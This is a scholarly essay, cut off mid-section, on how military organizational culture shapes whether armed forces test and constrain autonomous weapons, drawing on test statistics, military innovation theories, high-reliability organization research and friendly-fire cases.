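# How military organizational culture predicts willingness to test and constrain autonomous systems

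## What counts as testing and constraining an autonomous system?

Military organizational culture is the set of assumptions that members of an armed force share about what their job is, what counts as success and who may question whom. Historians and political scientists use the idea to explain why forces with similar equipment and similar enemies behave differently. The same question arises with autonomous weapons, because some forces demand proof that such a weapon behaves as intended and limit what it may do, while others field it on trust. "Culture", "autonomous" and "tested" all have loose everyday meanings, so they need defining before anyone can ask whether culture predicts this difference.

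### Organizational culture

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) defines organizational culture as a pattern of assumptions, ideas and beliefs about how a group should adapt to its surroundings and run its own affairs. In a military group, these include beliefs about the right way to fight. *The Culture of Military Organizations* (Mansoor and Murray) adds the symbols, rituals and myths through which members express such beliefs. The group may be a service (an army, navy, air force or marine corps) or a community, which is a career group within a service, such as naval aviators or submariners. Legro notes that large organizations rarely have a single culture, though one usually dominates in a strict hierarchy.

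Legro's main example is from September 3, 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. International rules forbade submarines to sink passenger ships without first providing for the people aboard. Hitler wanted the rules followed, and the commander of the submarine force had repeated the order to his captains that day. The evening was clear, and U-30 came close enough for its captain to recognize a liner. Legro argues that the captain attacked because the submarine force had trained its captains to attack trade aggressively and never miss an opportunity, but had hardly trained them to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones. The Royal Navy saw little value in submarine attacks on trade, and one of its submarines held its fire on a German liner despite strong incentives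 to shoot.

One captain's mistake on the first night of a war is weak evidence, and Legro concedes that chance is hard to rule out. Still, every captain had received the limit in writing, and it failed that night anyway.

A cultural explanation is circular if an analyst infers a careless culture from a skipped test and then uses that culture to explain why the service skipped it. Legro avoids this by first inferring a culture from doctrine, planning papers, correspondence, memoirs and internal exercises, and only then comparing it with what the force did.

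### Autonomous weapons and the people beside them

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a certain model.

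This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a missile battery running rules written decades ago can qualify, as can a neural network. There is still little agreement on what the term means, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats as a serious gap in US policy. Part of the difficulty is that one weapon combines several functions. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a guided munition may steer and trigger itself while a person chooses the target.

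Decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides, fall outside the definition. They raise the same problem of trust, because the person can follow the machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). On automation bias, Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to United Nations talks, which said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgment, however much formal control the operator has.

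### Two kinds of test, and who runs them

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A drone that recognizes 95% of tanks in clear photographs may meet its specification and still be useless to a crew that fights in smoke.

Weapons testing has a similar division, between developmental and operational tests. Developmental testing, the American term for a developer's trial, measures a system against its technical specification. The contractor and the military office buying the weapon usually run it. AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation*, a reference page on US defense purchasing, says the program manager is responsible for giving the contractor room to solve problems. In an operational test, typical users try the system under conditions close to combat. The National Academies'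 *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) adds that the system tested should represent the production model, someone should play the enemy and use countermeasures, and the users should have no more training than they would have in the field.

In the United States, each service has its own agency for operational tests, overseen by an independent Pentagon office. AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations* lists AFOTEC for the Air Force, OPTEVFOR for the Navy, and the Army's ATEC, which runs both developmental and operational tests. The agencies are independent of the office buying the weapon, but OPTEVFOR still advises the head of the Navy and its officers still belong to the Navy, so a service's culture can influence its testers.

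The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an air combat program built by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch it off. The pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel flying that had excited the developers in the simulator. Wallin treats this as a problem of user acceptance. It could equally be algorithm aversion or sound judgment about a dangerous maneuver, and only a further trial could show which.

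### Why learned software is harder to test

When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. Learned software has no such line because its behavior comes from training on examples. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) concludes that little can be learned from a single failure of such a system, and that only failure rates over many cases are meaningful. But those rates depend on the mix of cases. In his example, an image classifier fails to recognize 5% of cats and 15% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures a 6% error rate, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 14%, even though both test the same software honestly.

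A military tester seldom knows the right mix of test cases, because nobody can list everything a battlefield will contain. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025), who works for Scale AI, imagines surveillance software watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan would test the software on thousands of such ambiguous scenes. This is a good way to find faults, but by Wiesbrock's reasoning it is a poor way to estimate how often the software will fail in service, because a set of hard cases doesn't represent any real place.

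Opponents also change the mix on purpose, with decoys, jamming and disguise. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same CNAS event that military software used to get an upgrade every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. He expects AI to need updates within "hours and days", because otherwise an enemy will learn to defeat it.

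### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that a weapon fails once in every 1,000 engagements. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 0.999, and through n independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs a clean run so long that a weapon this bad would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

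Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same number, and 4,600 for 99% confidence. A target ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. The same calculation shows that a short series of live firings can establish little about a system's failure rate.

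| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A weapon that fails only once in 10,000 engagements, a tenth as often as the requirement allows, can also fail such a test, because it has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

What happens after a failure matters as much. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility offered to run 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th and the engineers repair it. Repeating the original test is not strict enough, because even a bad system will eventually pass if its owners can retry as often as they like.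 The early failure also lowers confidence in the quality of the work. Littlewood and Wright calculate that the repaired software needs 5,635 further trials without a failure, compared with 4,602 at the outset.

All of this holds only if the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and the distribution of inputs is the same in service as in the trials. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical" and reject "similar". They cite software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

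So when the battlefield changes, the statistical guarantee no longer applies, no matter how many trials supported it, though the result still holds for the old conditions. An engineer may argue that the differences don't matter, but that is a separate claim that someone has to check. Updating the system also removes the guarantee. Littlewood and Wright do give a repaired system credit for its earlier clean running, but they assume that the repair adds no new fault. That assumption is hard to defend for a retrained network, because training adjusts a great many parameters whose individual meaning nobody knows.

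Some systems change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine software agents that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It carries forward its past inferences mixed with observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The evidence from the original test becomes outdated, but nothing prompts a retest because the version number stays the same.

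Live trials cannot fully retest a system at Shanahan's pace of 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds. A simulator can, but DARPA's pilots showed what a simulator can miss. Shanahan suggests putting qualified testers in combat units. Richard and colleagues would give test evidence an expiry condition and a named owner. Either remedy would make testing a regular practice for the people who use a weapon, rather than a check it passes once. Outsiders can enforce a one-time check more easily than a regular practice, which is a reason to expect culture to matter more for learned systems than it did for older ones.

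### Forms of constraint

A constraint is any limit on what an autonomous system may do. It can sit in four places.

- In software: the Department of Defense wants autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator.
- In doctrine: a "fire and forget" missile homes on what its seeker finds, so crews follow firing procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in view.
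- In an approval rule: certain autonomous weapons need the consent of senior US officials before formal development and again before fielding.
- In a decision not to field: a service keeps a working weapon out of its units, by its own choice or because those officials refused.

Firlej and Taeihagh separate direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which testing supplies by justifying trust in how the machine performs. A tighter constraint reduces what a test has to cover. A gun that may fire only at missiles approaching a ship over open sea will meet far fewer kinds of object than one that guards a city street. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that current evidence cannot support broad claims about software agents, but that claims about a bounded mission may be defensible once the methods mature.

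### Adoption is a separate question

Whether a force wants a weapon is separate from whether it tests the weapon, so there are four possible combinations. A hypothetical drone that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself can illustrate them.

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Ordinary crews fly it against decoys and jamming, the service corrects what fails, and then buys it. | The service buys it after watching the maker's demonstration. |
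| Rejected | It attacks decoys in trials, and the service cancels it. | Officers who fly the same mission keep it out of the budget before any trial. |

A study that counted only purchases would not distinguish services that evaluated a system carefully before buying it from those that bought it on trust. It would also mistake refusals based on hostility for refusals based on evidence. A single service may also test some technologies much more than others. Between the world wars, the US Navy tested its aircraft carriers at length but its torpedoes hardly at all.

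Even a demand for tests is ambiguous, because an opponent can use one to block an unwanted weapon. This is easy to do because nobody can refute a request for more trials, and tightening the standard from 1 failure in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the number of failure-free trials needed from 3,000 to 300,000. To help tell the motives apart, an observer can check whether the group fixed the pass mark before the trials began and whether it holds the weapons it already likes to the same standard.

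Measuring the link between culture and testing directly would mean scoring each separately across many services or communities, then comparing the scores. None of the works above does this. Legro compares culture with restraint in war but does not cover testing. Richard and colleagues review 240 documented testing practices to see what the methods assume about the machine, but do not compare the organizations that use them. Firlej and Taeihagh study formal rules but not how military personnel apply them. A link between culture and testing therefore has to be pieced together from research on other questions.

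## What do theories of military innovation predict about testing?

Research on military innovation, meaning a major change in how an armed force fights, is mostly about why some forces adopt a new weapon or method and others do not. It covers testing only as a step toward adoption. But each of the main theories makes assumptions about what officers want, and these imply who would demand a test, who would avoid one, and what would happen to a bad result.

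### Services that avoid uncertainty

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars using two theories. Organization theory predicts that a service, like any large bureaucracy, will try to keep its work predictable and therefore resist change. Balance-of-power theory predicts that a government that fears attack will force the service to change. Britain in the late 1930s fits both theories. The Royal Air Force preferred to build bombers, but civilian ministers pushed it toward the fighters that defended the country in 1940.

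*Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes from Posen's course on MIT OpenCourseWare, attributes the uncertainty to the years that most forces spend without any reliable test of their equipment, organization or tactics. Armies almost never move a full corps of two or three divisions just to see what goes wrong, because it costs so much. An agreed doctrine helps hold a force together in the first days of a war, so officers may prefer a poor one that everybody knows to none at all. The notes raise the question of whether anyone would change a doctrine on the eve of war, even if someone could prove it wrong.

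These theories predict that a service will avoid tests that might discredit its way of fighting, so outsiders will have to impose them. They also predict that the service will try to control what outsiders learn. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, went to great lengths to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. A service can hide test results just as easily by classifying them.

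The same dislike of uncertainty can also favor testing, because a weapon that picks its own targets makes conditions less predictable for nearby troops. The notes cite the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought a better weapon meets little resistance until it upsets doctrine, tactics or organization. On this reasoning, how hard a service tests a weapon would depend more on the threat to its doctrine than on the danger to people. A service would readily approve a self-guiding missile that fits its existing launchers but demand long trials of a drone that would replace a squadron's pilots, even if the missile were more likely to hit friendly troops.

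### Officers who build a career path

Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) attributes innovation mainly to respected senior officers. They notice that the security environment has changed and form a "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn this theory into concrete tasks and create promotion paths for the officers who perform them. Without a war to test the theory, they rely on simulation in war games and exercises. Rosen finds that civilian leaders had little influence on the mostly American innovations he studies.

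If so, the demand for tests should come from officers inside the service who need to win over their colleagues. *Playing War* (Kendall 2022) draws on archives and more than 70 interviews to study three American programs, and concludes that peacetime experiments are more valuable for building agreement than for discovering facts about future war. In the early 1980s, for example, the US Army used its 9th Infantry Division to develop a fast motorized force that relied on precision weapons instead of armor. The division passed a series of evaluations, but its backers never won over the Army's development organization. The division went on using makeshift equipment, and in 1989 it became ordinary mechanized infantry. A long record of experiments is therefore weak evidence that a service wanted to find out whether something worked.

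A new career path makes the problem worse over time. At first, its founders need results to persuade skeptics. Once several hundred officers depend on the weapon for their next promotion, a failed trial threatens all of them, and they also know best how to design a trial the weapon will pass. Rosen's argument therefore implies that officers have reasons both to experiment and to hide what they find.

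A pilot who has to fly an aircraft in combat wants to know its faults, whatever the effect on the pilot's career, because those faults could be fatal. An officer who commands drones from a distant base has the same career stake without the same physical danger, so officers should be less candid about the faults of uncrewed weapons.

### Rivals who look for faults

Owen Cote and Harvey Sapolsky, political scientists at MIT, trace innovation to competition between services. Cote's 1996 dissertation explains the US Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles this way. Sapolsky and two co-authors, quoted in Kuo's *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), see resistance to innovation as useful because it helps "to separate the truly good from the merely new".

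A service that stands to lose money or a mission to another service's weapon has a motive to find the weapon's flaws, and often the expertise to do so. An air force with piloted bombers, for example, would want to know whether the navy's long-range drones can survive jamming. Testing should therefore be most rigorous where two services compete for the same mission.

Services can also agree not to interfere with each other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, General William DePuy, who led the US Army's training and doctrine command in the 1970s, decided that changing the Army was hard enough without changing the Air Force too. He in effect agreed privately to leave everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the Air Force. After such an agreement, neither side gains much by examining the other's weapons. The notes add that officers have only one possible employer and usually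 can't switch countries, which gives them a reason to keep quarrels private.

A rival does not want a fair test either. It will publicize a failure and ignore a success, so rivalry can reveal faults without producing an unbiased estimate of how often a weapon fails.

### Beliefs that make a test seem unnecessary

Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) studies the French and British armed forces of the same period and rejects the idea that military organizations naturally prefer to attack. Kier argues that civilians set limits on a service, and the service's culture shapes how it responds. In 1928 French politicians cut conscription to one year. French officers concluded, though nothing in the law required it, that men with so little training could only defend, and the army adopted a defensive doctrine.

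Officers have little reason to run a trial on a question they regard as settled. Kier's argument therefore predicts that a service will test some things thoroughly and overlook others, while Posen's predicts a more general reluctance to test. In *The Masks of War* (1989), RAND analyst Carl Builder wrote that the US Navy measures itself by its number of ships, the Air Force by the performance of its aircraft, and the Army by its number of soldiers. An air force that fits this description would measure a drone's speed and range carefully, but might pay much less attention to how the drone behaves when it loses contact with its operator.

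A service's identity can also affect which tests it chooses. Mansoor and Murray contrast the Marine Corps, which prides itself on deploying rapidly at the president's orders, with the Army, which is designed to fight and win the nation's wars. Marines might first test whether a drone works straight off a ship, while soldiers might first test whether ordinary units can maintain thousands of drones for years. Either service could test seriously and still miss a fault that the other's tests would have found.

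In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes Kier's account of the French and British defeat, blaming poor execution of the doctrines rather than the doctrines themselves. This objection doesn't refute Kier's explanation of how the French army arrived at its doctrine, but it shows how hard it is to prove that an untested belief caused a disaster.

### Money and organizational capacity

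The adoption-capacity theory in Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of an innovation by how much it costs and how much a force must reorganize to use it, rather than by culture as such. The cost matters less if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. A force can reorganize more easily if it defines its main tasks broadly, already spends on experiments and is not too old and resistant to change. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization, so few countries operate them well.

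The same two quantities should limit testing. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a force needs roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial destroys the weapon, the drones alone would cost $1.5 million at $500 each and $150 million at $50,000 each. A force that planned to buy only 200 of the $50,000 drones could not run the trials. Cheap drones will also reach many forces that have no test range or testers, and these forces may skip tests more because they lack resources than because they are indifferent.

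### Where the predictions conflict

These explanations can all be partly right, but they disagree about what an observer should find.

| Explanation | When testing should be hardest | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Outsiders can order trials and see the results | A service runs hard trials of its own favored methods with nobody pressing it |
| Career paths | Advocates still have to persuade their colleagues | Officers with careers in a weapon publicize its failures |
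| Rivalry | Two services want the same mission | A service tests just as hard when it has no competitor |
| Culture | The service regards the question as open | Services with very different beliefs test the same things equally hard |
| Capacity | Trials are cheap and the force has testers | A rich, well-staffed force skips a cheap test |

Posen and Rosen differ most sharply over the role of civilians. If a government closed its independent test office, Posen's theory predicts weaker trials of favored weapons, while Rosen's predicts little change for a weapon whose supporters still have to convince other officers. Rivalry and career paths can also conflict within a program. The officers who run the trials want the program to survive and officers elsewhere want its budget, so the outcome may depend on who controls the data.

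### Innovation that does harm

Most of this research assumes that innovation is good. Kuo reports that Adam Grissom's 2006 review of the field found that scholars studied only reforms that had made forces more effective. Rosen left out clearly mistaken innovations because an extensive search of US military history had turned up no clear-cut case. Posen was more cautious. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes his view that neither innovation nor stability "should be valued a priori".

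A study that includes only successful innovations cannot show that experiments helped, even if most of those innovations involved them, because it has no failures for comparison.

Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College who published a version of his argument in *International Security* in 2022, expects harmful innovation when a service's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink. Officers then doubt that they can carry out their missions and fear for the future of their service. They take radical proposals seriously because these promise more for less, they read thin evidence generously, and the service develops a new method faster than it checks it. To pay for the new method, the service cuts its old ones before it knows whether the new one works. When only one of the two pressures is present, Kuo expects slower change, with more time for war games, exercises and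 outside criticism.

His main case is the British army between the wars. It had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the globe and honor commitments in Europe, but it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within two years of the 1918 armistice. Its budget estimates fell by a quarter between 1922 and 1926. As a solution, tank enthusiasts, whose leading writers were J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, proposed brigades made up almost entirely of tanks, which would need little help from infantry or artillery.

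The army did test the idea. In 1927 an experimental mechanized force had to seize some high ground, and an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with its own tanks and armored cars, held the force to a stalemate. Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, said openly that he had planned them to bring out the force's limitations. In 1934 a larger force had three days to break through an infantry division's lines and destroy its supply and command centers. The defenders got behind the force, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won.

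None of this changed the army's course. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, which the exercises represented with flags, because flags cost far less than guns. Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander, George Lindsay, rather than on their principles. The army's last prewar design for an armored division had one infantry battalion, while four later became standard. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Germans but still performed poorly.

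Liddell Hart's objection to the flags was reasonable, and the experimental force did lack suitable vehicles. Peacetime trials are always artificial, so a disappointed advocate can always find an excuse. But the army used the excuses only to discount results that went against the tanks. In September 1927 its professional head, George Milne, told the experimental force that it was working on "absolutely the right lines". The trials couldn't justify that much confidence if they were too crude to count against the tanks.

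By contrast, when exercises between 1927 and 1929 showed that the German army's plan for a guerrilla war against invaders would not work, the army never adopted it. In Kuo's account, the German army faced a smaller gap between its resources and its commitments. He uses Germany to illustrate his theory rather than to test it, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The British case does not clearly favor the cultural explanation either. Kuo's explanation predicts poor testing in any service with too little money for its missions, whatever its members believe. Opinion also did not divide neatly by career group. Milne and his successor, both artillerymen, backed the all-tank brigade, while Lindsay, a tank officer, came to argue for a division that mixed tanks with other arms. The case does show that demanding tests and acting on the results are separate habits, since the British army would have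 rated highly on a count of trials.

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two American comparisons, one on preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War and one on the Army's pentomic division, a 1950s design for nuclear battlefields that the Army soon replaced. If Kuo is right about these cases, Rosen's search missed some failures.

Part of the pressure to skip tests comes from the belief that the first force to field a weapon gains a lasting advantage. According to The Signal (2025), *Innovation and Adaptation in War* by Matthew Tattar, also of the Naval War College, argues that opponents copy and counter new technology so quickly that this advantage soon disappears. If he is right, a service would lose less by stopping to test than its leaders fear. But a long test could be pointless if the enemy countered the weapon before the test ended.

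### Is a cultural explanation circular?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s over how to keep cultural explanations from becoming circular. In 1995 Alastair Iain Johnston criticized Colin Gray and other early writers on strategic culture, the beliefs about war that a whole country shares, for counting behavior as part of culture. If behavior is part of culture, the two can never conflict, so no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Johnston instead extracted a ranked list of preferences from a country's strategic texts, checked whether the texts were consistent with one another, and only then compared the list with what the country's leaders did.

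Gray argued in 1999 that culture is the context in which people act as well as a cause of their actions. He thought it was a mistake to treat culture as a separate variable because strategists cannot step outside their own. This view may well describe how officers live and think, but it doesn't help predict which of two services will test a weapon, because a prediction requires a cause that someone can observe before the effect.

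Desch argued more broadly in *Culture Clash* (1998) that cultural theories are at best a useful supplement to realism, the view that states respond mainly to power and material threats. He argued that culture is hard to define and measure, and that some scholars treat every culture as unique, which makes it impossible to generalize. He also thought that cultural theorists chose easy cases rather than "hard" ones, where a cultural explanation would have to outperform a material one under unfavorable conditions.

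In *Isms and Schisms*, Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) replied that realism has the same trouble with measurement. One of its standard definitions of national power combines population, territory, resources, political stability and competence without ranking them. Duffield added that even a unique culture can yield testable predictions if it has visible consequences. He also offered Germany and Japan as hard cases, since some realists had expected both to seek nuclear weapons after the Cold War and neither had done so by 1999. Farrell suggested narrowing culture to norms, which are a group's shared beliefs about who its members are and how they should behave.

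These replies show that it is possible in principle to measure culture. To measure it in an armed service, researchers need evidence that predates the outcome and comes from a different source, as Legro did with submarine forces. Three kinds of record are especially useful.

- Training manuals show whether a service lets the opposing side win its exercises.
- Promotion lists show whether officers who reported failures went on to senior posts.
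- Budgets show what a service paid to test its older weapons. Spending on tests of the new weapon is part of the outcome, so it can't also serve as evidence of the cause.

The British tank trials show how this would work. In April 1928 the *Army Quarterly* dismissed Victor Germains, a critic of all-tank forces, as "theoretical rather than practical". A researcher could record that as one sign of how the army received bad news, add others from the same years, and use them to predict how it would treat the defeat of 1934. Ideally, whoever codes the early documents would not know what happened later.

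Even if the hostility to critics came before the poor use of the trials, the budget cuts of the 1920s could have caused both. The hostility would then predict the outcome without causing it. Duffield points out that culture's independent influence should be easiest to see when outside conditions change and behavior does not, for example when a service's budget recovers but its officers keep explaining away failed tests.

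Another approach is to compare groups that face similar conditions. Long's *First War Syndrome* does this for counterinsurgency, using British and American campaigns in Kenya, South Vietnam and Iraq to test culture against rival explanations, including civilian intervention and a rational response to the environment. For weapons testing, two services of one country are a good comparison because they share a government, laws and usually an enemy. But their missions differ, which can make one service's weapons easier to test than the other's.

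## What makes an organization look for its own failures?

Theories of military innovation mostly explain why officers would avoid a test. Sociologists and engineers who study dangerous work have looked at organizations that seem to search for their own faults. They have argued since the 1980s about how much this vigilance achieves. Some think a well-run organization can operate a hazardous technology almost without accidents, while others think certain technologies will fail however well people run them.

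### Carrier flight decks

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report on months of training and deployment aboard two US aircraft carriers. Serious accidents were rare, although theory suggested that these ships should have frequent disasters. Jets land on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs, many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. The researchers grouped carriers with air traffic control and an electricity grid as high reliability organizations, which run a dangerous technology with very few accidents by constantly looking for signs of failure.

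On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, any sailor who notices a danger, even the lowest-ranking, must halt flight operations without asking a superior first. The usual hierarchy still exists, but events on deck can move too fast to wait for orders. Nobody punishes a sailor for a false alarm, and officers often publicly praise sailors for correct ones.

The crew also checks its own work continuously. Before each landing, separate teams set four engines by hand so that the cables stopping the aircraft suit its weight. Up to a dozen people listen as the settings are read out, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. If the settings were independent, that record would support a rate of such errors below about 3 in a million with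 95% confidence, but few weapons are used nearly that often before a war.

Karl Weick and colleagues later put "preoccupation with failure" first among five hallmarks of these organizations. People report near misses and treat them as warnings rather than as proof that the safeguards work. This preoccupation also makes them cautious about new equipment. The carrier crews still logged radar data with grease pencils, and they changed a procedure only after a unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea. A community with these habits should demand similar proof from an autonomous system.

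The same crews were reluctant to admit they were unready. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money, it had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the referees eased their evaluation to compensate. Rochlin and colleagues observed higher risks to people and equipment.

### Accidents that no culture prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* argues that system accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision next month.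 Dams have the tight coupling without the complexity.

Three Mile Island was both tightly coupled and complex. Four things went wrong at once, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for discussion, but a complex system needs local judgment because only people on the spot can work out what is happening. Perrow doubts that an organization can provide both at once. He thinks people can prevent the far more common accidents in which a single component fails, so his theory still leaves a large role for culture.

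Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability research. Perrow defined complexity and coupling so loosely that, as he admitted, he may have inferred them partly from how often each industry had accidents. The reliability researchers studied only organizations with good records, so they cannot show that the practices they saw caused those records. Comparing good and bad performers would provide better evidence. Reason (1997) reports that the risk to passengers varies 42-fold among the world's airlines and attributes most of the difference to culture, though richer airlines may also have better airports and maintenance.

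Leveson and colleagues also argue that carriers are easier to run safely than they look. In peacetime, when the researchers visited, a captain can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. The sailor who can halt a landing has only that one decision to make, and halting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic at sea. An air defense crew has no similarly safe choice, because holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but may leave the crew exposed to an incoming missile.

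Carrier crews had also had decades to learn their technology, and they knew almost everything technical about it because big changes came slowly. Learned software is less well understood and changes faster, so a service could copy everything carrier crews did and still miss a fault in a neural network.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety of US nuclear weapons. He chose this case because it should have favored the reliability school: no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, the people in charge were highly disciplined, and everyone involved badly wanted to prevent an accidental war. Sagan used formerly classified archives to examine individual incidents, including some from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. For each incident, he checked whether the conditions either theory named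 were present and whether they had affected safety.

Sagan found a hidden history of nuclear close calls and concluded that normal accident theory explained it better than high reliability theory did. Backup devices sometimes created new dangers. Perrow, who has a stake in the result because he developed normal accident theory, emphasizes Sagan's finding that units protected their own interests, so they often failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew lessons that made things worse. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes one close call, a false alarm in 1979, when data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same moment as a brief circuit failure and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

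Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the country was or how well its layers of defense worked. The absence of any accidental detonation doesn't settle the question, because Perrow also expects such accidents to be rare. Sagan's evidence on learning is harder to reconcile with effective defenses. If the defenses were working as intended, each near miss should have led to a correction, but he found that many did not.

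### How good rules decay

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Mi-24s (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and a US radar aircraft was controlling both flights. But the helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and transmitting an identification code the fighter pilots did not expect.

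In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, then an Army lieutenant colonel, calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". He attributes it to "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on every other. On most days the units hardly interact, so the full rules seem a waste of effort and each unit adopts shortcuts that suit its own work. The shortcuts do no harm until the units suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

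Before the accident, senior leaders had seen no problem. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that peacekeeping flights had needed no special training because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". After the accident, the military took hundreds of corrective steps, most of which Perrow considers irrelevant. Crews can also drift away from new rules, and a longer rulebook gives them more steps to skip when they are busy.

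Neither a single accident nor a list of failures can show how common drift is. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) argues that a recent friendly-fire shootdown over Kuwait repeated failures seen in the Gulf since 1987. But as Perrow says of industrial plants, nobody investigates the ones where the same conditions existed and nothing happened.

Some constraints are more vulnerable to drift than others. If doctrine requires an operator to confirm every target that a weapon proposes, the operator may start confirming by reflex after several hundred nights of correct proposals, even though the rule and the weapon have not changed. A software limit is less vulnerable, but crews may still loosen its settings for convenience. A trial held before the weapon enters service would not reveal either change.

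### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is an unusually thorough attempt to stop this kind of decay. The Navy started it after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the exact cause is unknown but that a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have lifted the submarine to the surface.

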